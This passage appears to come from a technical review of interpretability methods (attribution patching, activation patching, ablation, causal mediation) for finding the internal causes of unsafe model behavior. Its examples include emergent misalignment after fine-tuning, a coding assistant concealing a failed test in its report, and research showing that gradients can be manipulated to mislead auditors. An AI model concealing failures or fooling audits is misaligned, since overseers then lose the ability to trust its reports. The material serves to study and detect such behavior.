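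The newer method needs only the misbehaving model. The researchers take a prompt that sometimes leads to bad completions and sometimes to good ones, and sample one of each. For latent $i$ with direction $d_i$, at token $t$ of the prompt, the score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = (g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the completion's log-probability and $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts. This is the earlier attribution formula for a single direction, with the average as the baseline. The researchers average the score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, and average again over many pairs. Ablating each latent separately would take one run per latent, and their SAEs typically have two million.

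Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations $h_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ. The score therefore estimates which latents active on the prompt raised the probability of the bad completion relative to the good one. It can't explain why the model wrote the bad completion one time and the good one another, because that depends on random token sampling.

The first case was a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which then also misbehaved in unrelated areas (called emergent misalignment). The researchers used 35 pairs of completions to select the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. Many of these latents had directions close to the output vectors of words like "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". In the second case, the researchers used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should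 not have.

The researchers tested all the selected latents by steering. They subtracted each latent's direction in the misaligned model to see whether misbehavior fell, and added it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether misbehavior appeared. GPT-5 graded the completions in the first case. For comparison, they also steered with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and the well-behaved model. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could move the behavior in either direction, and those latents had a larger average effect.

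This is good evidence that attribution finds more useful candidates than activation differences do. But part of the advantage may come from a better-matched comparison rather than the formula, because the attribution list comes from comparing good and bad completions by a single model, while the activation-difference list comes from comparing two models.

The same latent came first in both attribution lists. Adding it also had the largest effect of any tested latent in both cases, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. (These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the model showed none before steering.) The latent activated most strongly on heated political arguments, and steering with it produced completions that GPT-5 described as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative"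 feature.

The experiment shows that adding this direction, at the steering strength used, is enough to produce both behaviors in a model that otherwise behaves well. It doesn't show that the direction is the only cause, since many other latents on the same lists also changed the behavior. The 53 and 40 percent figures come from adding the latent, so they aren't evidence that the misaligned model needs it. The fine-tuned model might rarely activate the latent as strongly as steering does.

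The steering produced violent rhetoric, which most grading rules will probably count as misaligned whether or not it resembles the fine-tuned model's bad answers. If those answers were mostly calm and false, a latent that makes answers incendiary would explain them poorly. It would help to compare the kinds of misaligned answers as well as their number. The latent's label also calls for some caution, because Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated descriptions of latents can score well even on random structure, but here the steered completions independently support the label.

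### Deletion and randomization tests

Steering every candidate takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to check whether attribution scores are reliable. The most common is to delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's confidence falls. One version averages the fall after removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Another keeps only those tokens and checks whether the model stays confident.

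A large fall in a model's score after words are deleted is hard to interpret, because text with half its words missing is unlike the training data and may lower the score for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test that could separate the effects of unnatural inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. They found none, so they proposed axioms that an attribution method should satisfy.

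Averaging over many tokens can also hide an error in the most important one. In two models that answer questions about images, Liu and colleagues found that attention weights did well on some of the deletion tests but badly on their sign test. Integrated gradients failed the sign test in 4 percent of cases for one model and 23 percent for another.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution scores depend on the trained model at all. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps over the image. A map that explains what the model learned should change when those weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same map for a network with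 random weights. In another test, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between image and label to explain.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input produced maps that still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized much of the network, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline came largely from the picture itself. The maps would have looked like convincing explanations even though the network had lost what it had learned. The same could happen with text if certain tokens have unusually long vectors.

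*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against guided backpropagation. It repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed. The result therefore depends partly on the task. Passing also shows only that a score depends on the weights, not that it identifies the right component.

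### Models with misleading gradients

A gradient can be large even when the effect on the output is small. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000a)$ to $y$ in the saturation example changes the output by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient by up to 10, about 150 times the original gradient.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a language classifier's gradients can be changed with little effect on its answers. They trained a small "facade" network to have steep gradients at the first word of a text but nearly uniform outputs, then merged it with a normal classifier. The merged model gave the same answer as the original on 99 percent of texts in a sentiment task and 98 percent in a reasoning task. In the sentiment task, the share of texts whose first word had the highest gradient score rose from 8.3 to 99.5 percent.

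Integrated gradients was much more resistant, and its figure rose only from 2.2 to 2.8 percent. This is expected because steep ripples mostly cancel when the gradient is summed along a path. But the figure reached 47.8 percent when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

Wang and colleagues considered a developer who wants to mislead an outside auditor, for example about a classifier's gender bias. An investigator who trusts the developer has less reason to worry about deliberate manipulation, but the result still matters because it shows that two models can behave almost identically and have completely different gradients.

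### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score its own function would get. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

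The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution score and wants to know how the model behaves near the actual input, for instance whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Under the theorem's conditions, every rule for answering from the score satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip does as well as the rule. If the null hypothesis is that the output rises, specificity is how often the rule accepts that hypothesis when the output does rise, and sensitivity is how often it rejects it when the output falls. Each rate is for the model in the class that gives the lowest value.

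The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighborhood in question, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the input with different behavior elsewhere, as large neural networks are. Two models can then behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same score, because they also differ between the input and the baseline.

In the saturation example, the integrated gradient at $a = 1$ is 0.99, yet moving $a$ up or down by 0.1 changes $y$ by only about 0.01. The plain gradient describes this small change correctly but describes badly the large change from the baseline to $a = 1$, which integrated gradients measures correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

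The theorem is about the worst case, so some scores from real models may still be useful. But experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets suggest that the problem is common. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of them. Gradients and other local methods did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the image datasets.

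Setting one component to its baseline value is a large change, and if nothing else varies, a complete method's score for that component exactly equals the change in the model's output. The theorem doesn't apply to attribution patching, which isn't complete, but attribution patching uses a straight-line approximation that may be inaccurate. For questions about local behavior, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model many times. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 evaluations detect sensitivity to a small change over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

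### Agreement with real interventions

Researchers can check attribution patching directly by patching the same components one at a time and comparing the results. They don't do this for every component because it would take too much computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and patching each one would take a separate run. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

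Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. The first is saturated attention, which works like the sigmoid above. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. The second is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a net effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 25 percent, the head's attribution score is zero. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting attribution scores.

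Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, think the main problem lies further downstream. The error of the straight-line estimate for a change $\delta$ in an activation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Layer normalization was a natural suspect, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found attribution patching no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without it.

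Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing the curvature term, once or at several steps between the two activations. In the saturation example, a single correction raises the estimated drop from 0.07 to 0.39, and five steps give 0.99. The table shows results for real models. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a share of the range of true effects.

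| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 20% | 8% | 4% | Too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 69% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

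The error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69 percent across the 14 combinations of model and task. The corrections worked very well in some cases, but one increased the error because the change in activation was too large for a single step.

The results for factual recall are puzzling. Integrated gradients here varies one head at a time, so with enough steps it should match the measured effect exactly. Yet it agrees with the five-step correction to within about half a percentage point, and both are far from the measurement. Too few steps is therefore an unlikely explanation. The estimates and the measurements may differ in some other respect, in which case computing the integral more accurately won't make them match.

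*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between their results (0.089). When the experimenters changed a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but real patching found a negative effect.

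### Choosing what to test

An investigator who knows only the attribution scores can't tell whether a case resembles GPT-2 in the table or π0.5. The scores are best used to rank candidates for real interventions. Kramár and colleagues recommend working down the list from the largest score, patching each component, and discarding the false positives.

False negatives are harder to detect, because components ranked too low on the list are never patched. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang divide the estimated curvature error by the attribution score and flag components whose ratio exceeds 0.3. This head's ratio was 1.32. In a test on Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64 percent of the components it flagged were false alarms.

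Patching some components can also improve the estimated scores of the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched a small, representative sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B, took the median error of their estimated scores, and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount. They used the rest of their computing time to patch the neurons with the largest scores. The average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when they used the same total computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons.

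The sample has to be representative. Taking the shift from only the top-scoring neurons made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on one set of prompts and applied to others were less dependable. They cut the error of average effects by 75 to 79 percent for factual recall but raised it by 52 percent for one model on the name task.

Nearly all these measurements come from short, artificial tasks with a single correct next word, whereas a misleading report by a coding assistant runs to many tokens. Lee and colleagues noted in 2025 that very few studies of this kind had dealt with real safety problems. Someone investigating a coding assistant's misleading report should therefore patch some low-scoring components as well. If 200 chosen at random all have little effect, the investigator can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of the rest matter, but that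 could still mean almost 1,500 out of 100,000 components. Kramár and colleagues test more components by patching random groups of the remaining ones together, which gives a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

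## Activation patching and ablation

An attribution score predicts what would happen if someone changed an activation. Activation patching makes the change and measures the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ as little as possible, one that produces the unsafe behavior and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the other run.
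4. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered activation.
5. Compute the same score for all three runs and compare.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes these runs, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, still describes them much the same way. Most changes since 2023 concern how to interpret the result.

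Suppose the model writes the phishing email when the user gives the purpose as "security training" and refuses when it is "personal revenge". The score $M$ is again the logit of "Subject" minus the logit of "I". If the investigator copies an activation from the behavior run into the contrast run, the normalized effect is

$$e = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{contrast}}}{M_{\text{behavior}} - M_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

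If the score is −2 in the contrast run, 4 in the behavior run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between the contrast and behavior runs. For a patch in the other direction, the numerator is $M_{\text{behavior}} - M_{\text{patched}}$. The effect can be negative or greater than 1, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts have nearly the same score.

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that process the language. Both phishing prompts ask for a phishing email, so a component that recognizes such requests will have about the same activation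 in both runs. Patching it will have little effect, even if the model couldn't refuse without it.

A large effect can also be trivial. Copying the entire activation at the last position after the last layer always gives an effect of 1, because the model computes the next token from that activation alone. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole activations to find the layers and positions where the difference appears, then moving on to individual heads and neurons.

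### Insertion and removal patches

The investigator also has to decide which run receives the patch, because the choice can change the result. Suppose one component registers that the user has a legitimate purpose, another registers that the request looks routine, and either signal is enough to make the model comply. Both are active in the behavior run and neither is active in the contrast run. Inserting one signal into the contrast run produces the email, but removing one from the behavior run changes nothing because the other is still there. If the model instead needs both signals to comply, inserting one does nothing and removing one prevents the email.

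| How the two components combine | Insert one | Remove one | Insert both | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Their equal contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An insertion patch may leave the output unchanged because the component holds only half of what the model needs, as the second row shows. An unchanged output therefore doesn't establish that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* says it does.

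Heimersheim and Nanda described the first two cases, and Chen, Yang and colleagues added the third in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). Most automated searches use only removal patches, so they can miss components that have a substitute. Chen and colleagues run both removal and insertion patches and sort the connections by which kind detects them. A connection that only insertion detects has a substitute, one that only removal detects works only in combination with another, and one that both detect contributes additively. The two kinds of patch need comparable cutoffs, because a mismatch can put an additive connection in the wrong group.

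Real components rarely fit one row exactly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two patches estimate different kinds of indirect effect, in the terms of causal mediation analysis. The removal effect minus the insertion effect is an interaction, which measures how much the component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the table, the interaction is −1 in the first row, +1 in the second and zero in the third.

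The main example is a small task that researchers understand unusually well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Earlier researchers had worked out, largely by hand, that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads form a circuit for this task, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Inserting one name mover's activation raised the score by 2.58, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.29. This head ranked first by insertion and twelfth by removal.

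Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one ranked in the top 26 by insertion, and the lowest ranked 139th. These heads matter only when other parts of the circuit are working, so inserting one alone has little effect.

How well the two rankings agree depends on the prompts. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996. For the name task, it was 0.92 when the contrast prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 on the name task and 0.10 on a task about comparing numbers.

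An investigator can use a close pair of prompts to find the parts of a model that distinguish two cases, but needs a more distant pair to find the parts that both cases use. When the contrast prompt only swapped the names, the removal ranking left four heads of the known circuit out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second with unrelated names. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so the heads that detect repetition account for less of the difference between the prompts.

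### Self-repair

Removing a component can understate its contribution even when no perfect substitute exists, because later layers may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work for a rough estimate that the backup restores about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the investigator sees only about 30 percent. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured single heads on ordinary training text. They found self-repair in many later layers of different models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and it varied between heads.

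In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent. An investigator who ignored effects below 20 percent would have discarded these heads, even though they write the answer. After the removal, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is close to the case that Mueller said nobody had documented, except that removing the name movers does have a small effect.

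Trying every combination of components would take far too long, so Gong and colleagues test each candidate twice. For a candidate $u$ and a set of main components $S$ that the investigator already knows, they compute

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is present}.$$

The effect here is how much the model's whole output distribution changes. A backup should score high, while a component that matters equally in both conditions should score zero. On the name task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed from the intact model. The method did worse on other sets of components, where the average rank correlation between growth and a separate measure of repair was about 0.12. It also requires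 finding the main components first.

A useful separate measure is to remove the main components while freezing the suspected backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups can't respond. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight known backups, the score fell by a further 0.57.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when a model seems to repair itself after an ablation, the cause is usually the loss of existing opposition rather than backup components switching on. In ordinary runs, some components push against the model's answer in proportion to the signal from the main component. Ablating the main component removes that signal and the opposition with it, so the answer weakens less than expected.

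Measuring a component only before and after an ablation can't show whether it switches on when the main signal fails or responds to that signal all along, since its contribution rises in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the main signal in steps. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true, where one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, rather than staying flat and then jumping as they would if they switched on only when the main signal failed. Of those 68, 52 moved against the main signal. One direction in Gemma opposed the correct answer by 2.1 units in normal runs and supported it by 3.9 after the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

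The straight lines are good evidence against a general emergency switch in this task. But the researchers had selected directions associated with words like "true" and "false", so 52 of 68 isn't an estimate for all components. They also measured only a single answer word, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds in longer text.

Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalization, which rescales everything that remains after an ablation. More recent measurements suggest that this part is small. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5 percent in the cases they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors at their original values, the backups still grew about 80 percent as much. Holding these factors fixed is a simple precaution, and it also made the backups easier to identify.

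Whether self-repair counts as an error depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether disabling a head will stop its model from writing phishing emails should use the small effect measured after repair. That effect is misleading if an investigator wants to know what the head contributed in the run that produced a particular email, and freezing the later components gives a closer estimate.

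### One component or many

Patching several components at once can reveal effects that single patches miss, but the joint effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. Zhang and Nanda tested a well-known finding about factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which came from patching several neighboring layers together. The joint patch had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on the number of layers. Patching one layer at a time showed only a weak peak. The layers may produce the effect jointly, in which case the result is real but should be attributed to the whole group rather than to the middle layer.

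Ablating more heads can even do less damage. In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the score by 4.75 when they ablated the circuit's 26 heads, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it toward the wrong name when the circuit was ablated. So when ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating every head, some of the damage attributed to the circuit comes from what the remaining heads do in its absence.

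Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that a head's overall interaction doesn't show which other heads it depends on. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the main name movers were present. The effects of other backups did change, and one went from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. To find out which case applies, researchers have to remove the two groups separately and then together.

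### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation doesn't need a contrast run. The investigator replaces the activation with zero, with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with its value on a randomly drawn prompt (resample ablation). Ahmad and colleagues point out that each replacement changes the signal by an amount the investigator didn't choose, even though all three sound like ways of deleting information.

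A neuron might have an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Patching swaps the two values, which changes the activation by 2. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which on the true statement moves it in the same direction but three times as far. On the false statement, zero is farther than 4 from the "true" value, so ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to delete.

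Mean ablation does better here if the average is about 5, halfway between the two values. But for another pair of statements with activations of 9 and 8, replacing both with 5 again makes a large change in one direction. With resampling, the size of the change depends on the random prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) favors resampling over the other two because it disturbs the usual range of activations least. A matched contrast run gives more control because the investigator knows what the replacement was supposed to change.

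Large changes can push activations outside their normal range. The model's output may then change because the model has broken down, or because the patch activated a pathway that ordinary runs don't use. Zhang and Nanda studied a version of patching that creates the contrast run by adding random noise to key words. In normal runs of the name task, the name movers placed 58 percent of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they placed 26 percent on the correct name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers should have repaired this, but it recovered only 49 percent of the lost score, compared with all of it when the contrast prompt used ordinary names instead of noise.

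The noise also changed which components looked important. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect for factual recall was two to five times as high with noise as with ordinary replacement words. On some arithmetic tasks, the ordinary words gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the higher peak from noise is false, but they recommend ordinary words whenever possible because the model has seen text like that before.

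This doesn't solve the problem entirely, because a patched run combines activations that may never occur together in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three more refined interventions: shifting activations by the average difference between two groups, passing them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and swapping them along directions learned for the purpose. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other, even when the model behaved as intended.

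An investigator can check for this by comparing the patched activations, and the attention patterns in later layers, with those from ordinary runs. Trying several replacement values between the two natural ones also helps. If the effect appears only when the activation is far outside that range, it is a poor explanation of an ordinary run.

### Choosing the measure

A score based on probability can hide large effects. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 1.5 percent in one context and from 30 to 76 percent in another. Probability also can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability, they overlooked a head known to push toward the wrong name, because the correct name had a probability of only 3 percent in the contrast run and could barely fall. Investigators of unsafe behavior could easily make the same mistake. If the model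 almost never writes the email in the contrast run, a component that suppresses the email will appear to do nothing there.

Both of the early guides therefore prefer the logit difference, but it can also rise when a patch merely damages the computation. Suppose the damage leaves "Subject" and "I" with equal logits. In the earlier example, the score would rise from −2 to 0, a normalized effect of 0.33, even though the patch carried no information about the email. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. If the logit for "I" fell and the logit for "Subject" didn't rise, general damage is a likely explanation.

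Yes-or-no grades, such as whether the finished text contains a usable phishing email, are closer to what people care about than the logit difference is, but they are poor for searching for the components responsible. When ten components contribute equally, a yes-or-no grade can attribute the whole effect to the one that pushes the model over the threshold. A sensible compromise is to search with the logit difference and then confirm the main findings with graded text.

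### From one word to an agent's report

Nearly all these measurements come from prompts with one correct next word. The coding assistant that conceals a failed test writes a whole report after a long session, which creates new difficulties.

The two runs must differ in their text before the report begins. Runs that share everything up to that point, as in OpenAI's study of paired completions, also share their activations, so there is nothing to patch. The investigator can create a usable pair by adding "If the tests cannot all pass, say so" to one prompt and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the other. The irrelevant sentence keeps later positions aligned, which makes it easier to match activations between the runs.

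Even then, the two sessions will soon diverge if the assistant generates them from scratch. Keeping the same logged actions in both prevents this, but the test then uses a session that the model might not have produced under the new instruction.

The report also affects itself. If a patch makes the assistant open with "All done", the rest of the report may conceal the failure just to stay consistent. The investigator can reduce this problem by writing two reports that differ only in the sentence about the failed test and computing

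$$M = \log p(\text{concealing report}) - \log p(\text{honest report})$$

with and without the patch. This needs no random sampling or grader. But it covers only two wordings, and a patched assistant might conceal the failure in a third way. Letting it write freely, many times, is still the better test of whether concealment becomes rarer.

The meaning of a patching result also depends on whether the patch applies at one position or at every token of the report. A single patch just before the report tests whether the model's internal state had already determined concealment by then. A patch at every token is closer to steering and can change many other things about the report, such as its length or tone.

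### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. Suppose removing head A prevents the phishing email, and so does removing a later head B. A may act through B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads A's output and strengthens it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components can't distinguish these arrangements.

Path patching changes a single connection. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the investigator can work out what B would have read if only A's contribution had been different:

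$$\tilde h_B = h_B - o_A + o_A^{\text{contrast}}.$$

Here $h_B$ is B's input in the behavior run, and $o_A$ is what A added to it. The investigator computes B's output from $\tilde h_B$, puts that output into the behavior run, and measures the score. Every other component still gets A's original output. If the score falls, the direct connection from A to B contributes to the behavior. If it doesn't, A may still affect B through a third component, and that path is tested separately.

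Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. If the contrast prompt consists of random words, insertion identifies only the neuron, because its activation already reflects both words. Removal identifies the head and the neuron but not how they connect. Path patching can then show that the neuron depends on "Nobel" through the head and on "Peace" directly.

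Path patching can require far more tests than patching individual heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has three connections if the investigator treats queries, keys and values separately. Path patching is therefore most useful after ordinary patching has produced a short list of candidates. It can also find components that ordinary patching misses. In Zhang and Nanda's main experiment, patching one head at a time detected at most one of the three name movers, and they concluded that finding the whole circuit had required both path patching and careful manual work.

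### The claim a patch supports

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching result as an estimate of an average:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\big[e(x, I)\big].$$

Like the estimand for the coding assistant, this average depends on the population of prompt pairs $\mathcal{D}$ and the score, which here is the normalized effect $e$. It also depends on $\Pi$, which describes how the investigator chose the interventions.

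An average also needs a margin of error. If the effect always lies between 0 and 1, a simple bound guarantees an error of at most 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, after 738 independent tests, provided the investigator fixed that number in advance. An investigator who checks the results continually and stops when they look convincing needs a wider margin, about 11 points after 738 tests under the simplest valid method. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that adapt to how much the results vary needed a tenth to a thirtieth as many tests.

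To keep the effect between 0 and 1, Asiaee counts negative values as 0 and values over 1 as 1. This clipping can make the average effect positive when the true average is zero. For example, if a patch raises the score by 20 percent of the gap on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 percent on the rest, the true average is zero but the clipped average is 10 percent. An investigator should plot the unclipped values first, especially because a component's opposite effects on different prompts may be more interesting than its average effect.

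A well-run patch might support the claim that, on 400 pairs of phishing requests, replacing head B's output at the last position with its value from the matched refusal run closed 35 percent of the gap in logit difference, plus or minus 7 points. The warning from Joshi and colleagues against calling such a component "the" mechanism also applies here. The result doesn't predict what zeroing the head would do. An insertion patch on the same head is also a separate experiment, and for the name mover in GPT-2 it gave an effect almost nine times as large.

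## Causal mediation analysis

The two patches on the GPT-2 name mover gave such different results because each measures a different part of the prompt's effect through that head. Causal mediation analysis defines those parts. Epidemiologists and computer scientists developed it to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, and how much does not. Here the cause is a feature of the prompt, the mediator is a model component, and the outcome is the unsafe output.

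*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's direct effect, one would give a patient the drug but hold the aspirin at the amount that patient takes without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

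In the phishing example, let $x = 1$ for the prompt that mentions "security training" and $x = 0$ for the one that mentions "personal revenge". $M(x)$ is the activation that some attention head has on prompt $x$. $Y(x, m)$ is the probability that the model writes the email when it reads prompt $x$ and the investigator sets the head's activation to $m$. Pearl's total effect, natural direct effect and natural indirect effect are then

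$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)),$$
$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)),$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)).$$

"Natural" means that the mediator takes a value it would have had under one of the two conditions. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at a level the investigator chooses, for example by zeroing the head in both runs. The two effects can differ. If a drug works only with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, the drug's natural direct effect is zero. Its controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

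Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already studied how to separate such effects. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they defined the same direct effect but also a total indirect effect, which starts from the other condition:

$$\mathrm{TIE} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)).$$

The direct effect and this indirect effect always add up to the total effect, whereas Pearl's direct and indirect effects do so only when the mediator's influence doesn't depend on the prompt's other effects, as in a linear system.

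An insertion patch produces $Y(0, M(1))$ and so estimates Pearl's indirect effect. A removal patch produces $Y(1, M(0))$. The total indirect effect is the drop from the behavior run to this patched run, and the direct effect is the rise from the contrast run to it.

### One head, 7 percent or 87 percent

Suppose the head's activation is a single number $m$, which is 0 on the revenge prompt and 1 on the training prompt, and the probability of the email is

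$$Y(x, m) = 0.05 + 0.10x + 0.05m + 0.60xm.$$

| Run | Prompt | Head's activation comes from | Probability of the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast run | Revenge | Revenge | 5% |
| Insertion patch | Revenge | Training | 10% |
| Removal patch | Training | Revenge | 15% |
| Behavior run | Training | Training | 80% |

The total effect is 75 percentage points and the direct effect is 10. The indirect effect through the head is 5 points (7 percent of the total) when measured from the revenge prompt and 65 points (87 percent) when measured from the training prompt. Both figures are correct, because the head's response to the stated purpose has almost no effect by itself, but the model rarely writes the email without it.

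The difference of 60 points is the interaction, which appears only when the head and the rest of the model both respond to the training purpose. Medical researchers usually credit it to the mediator. For example, *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, which uses the example of exercise and Parkinson disease, includes it in the "percentage mediated", which would be 87 percent here. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele's four-way scheme, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* extends, keeps it separate. That seems better for a model investigation, because "10 points direct, 5 indirect and 60 from the interaction" is much harder to misread than "87 percent" and barely longer.

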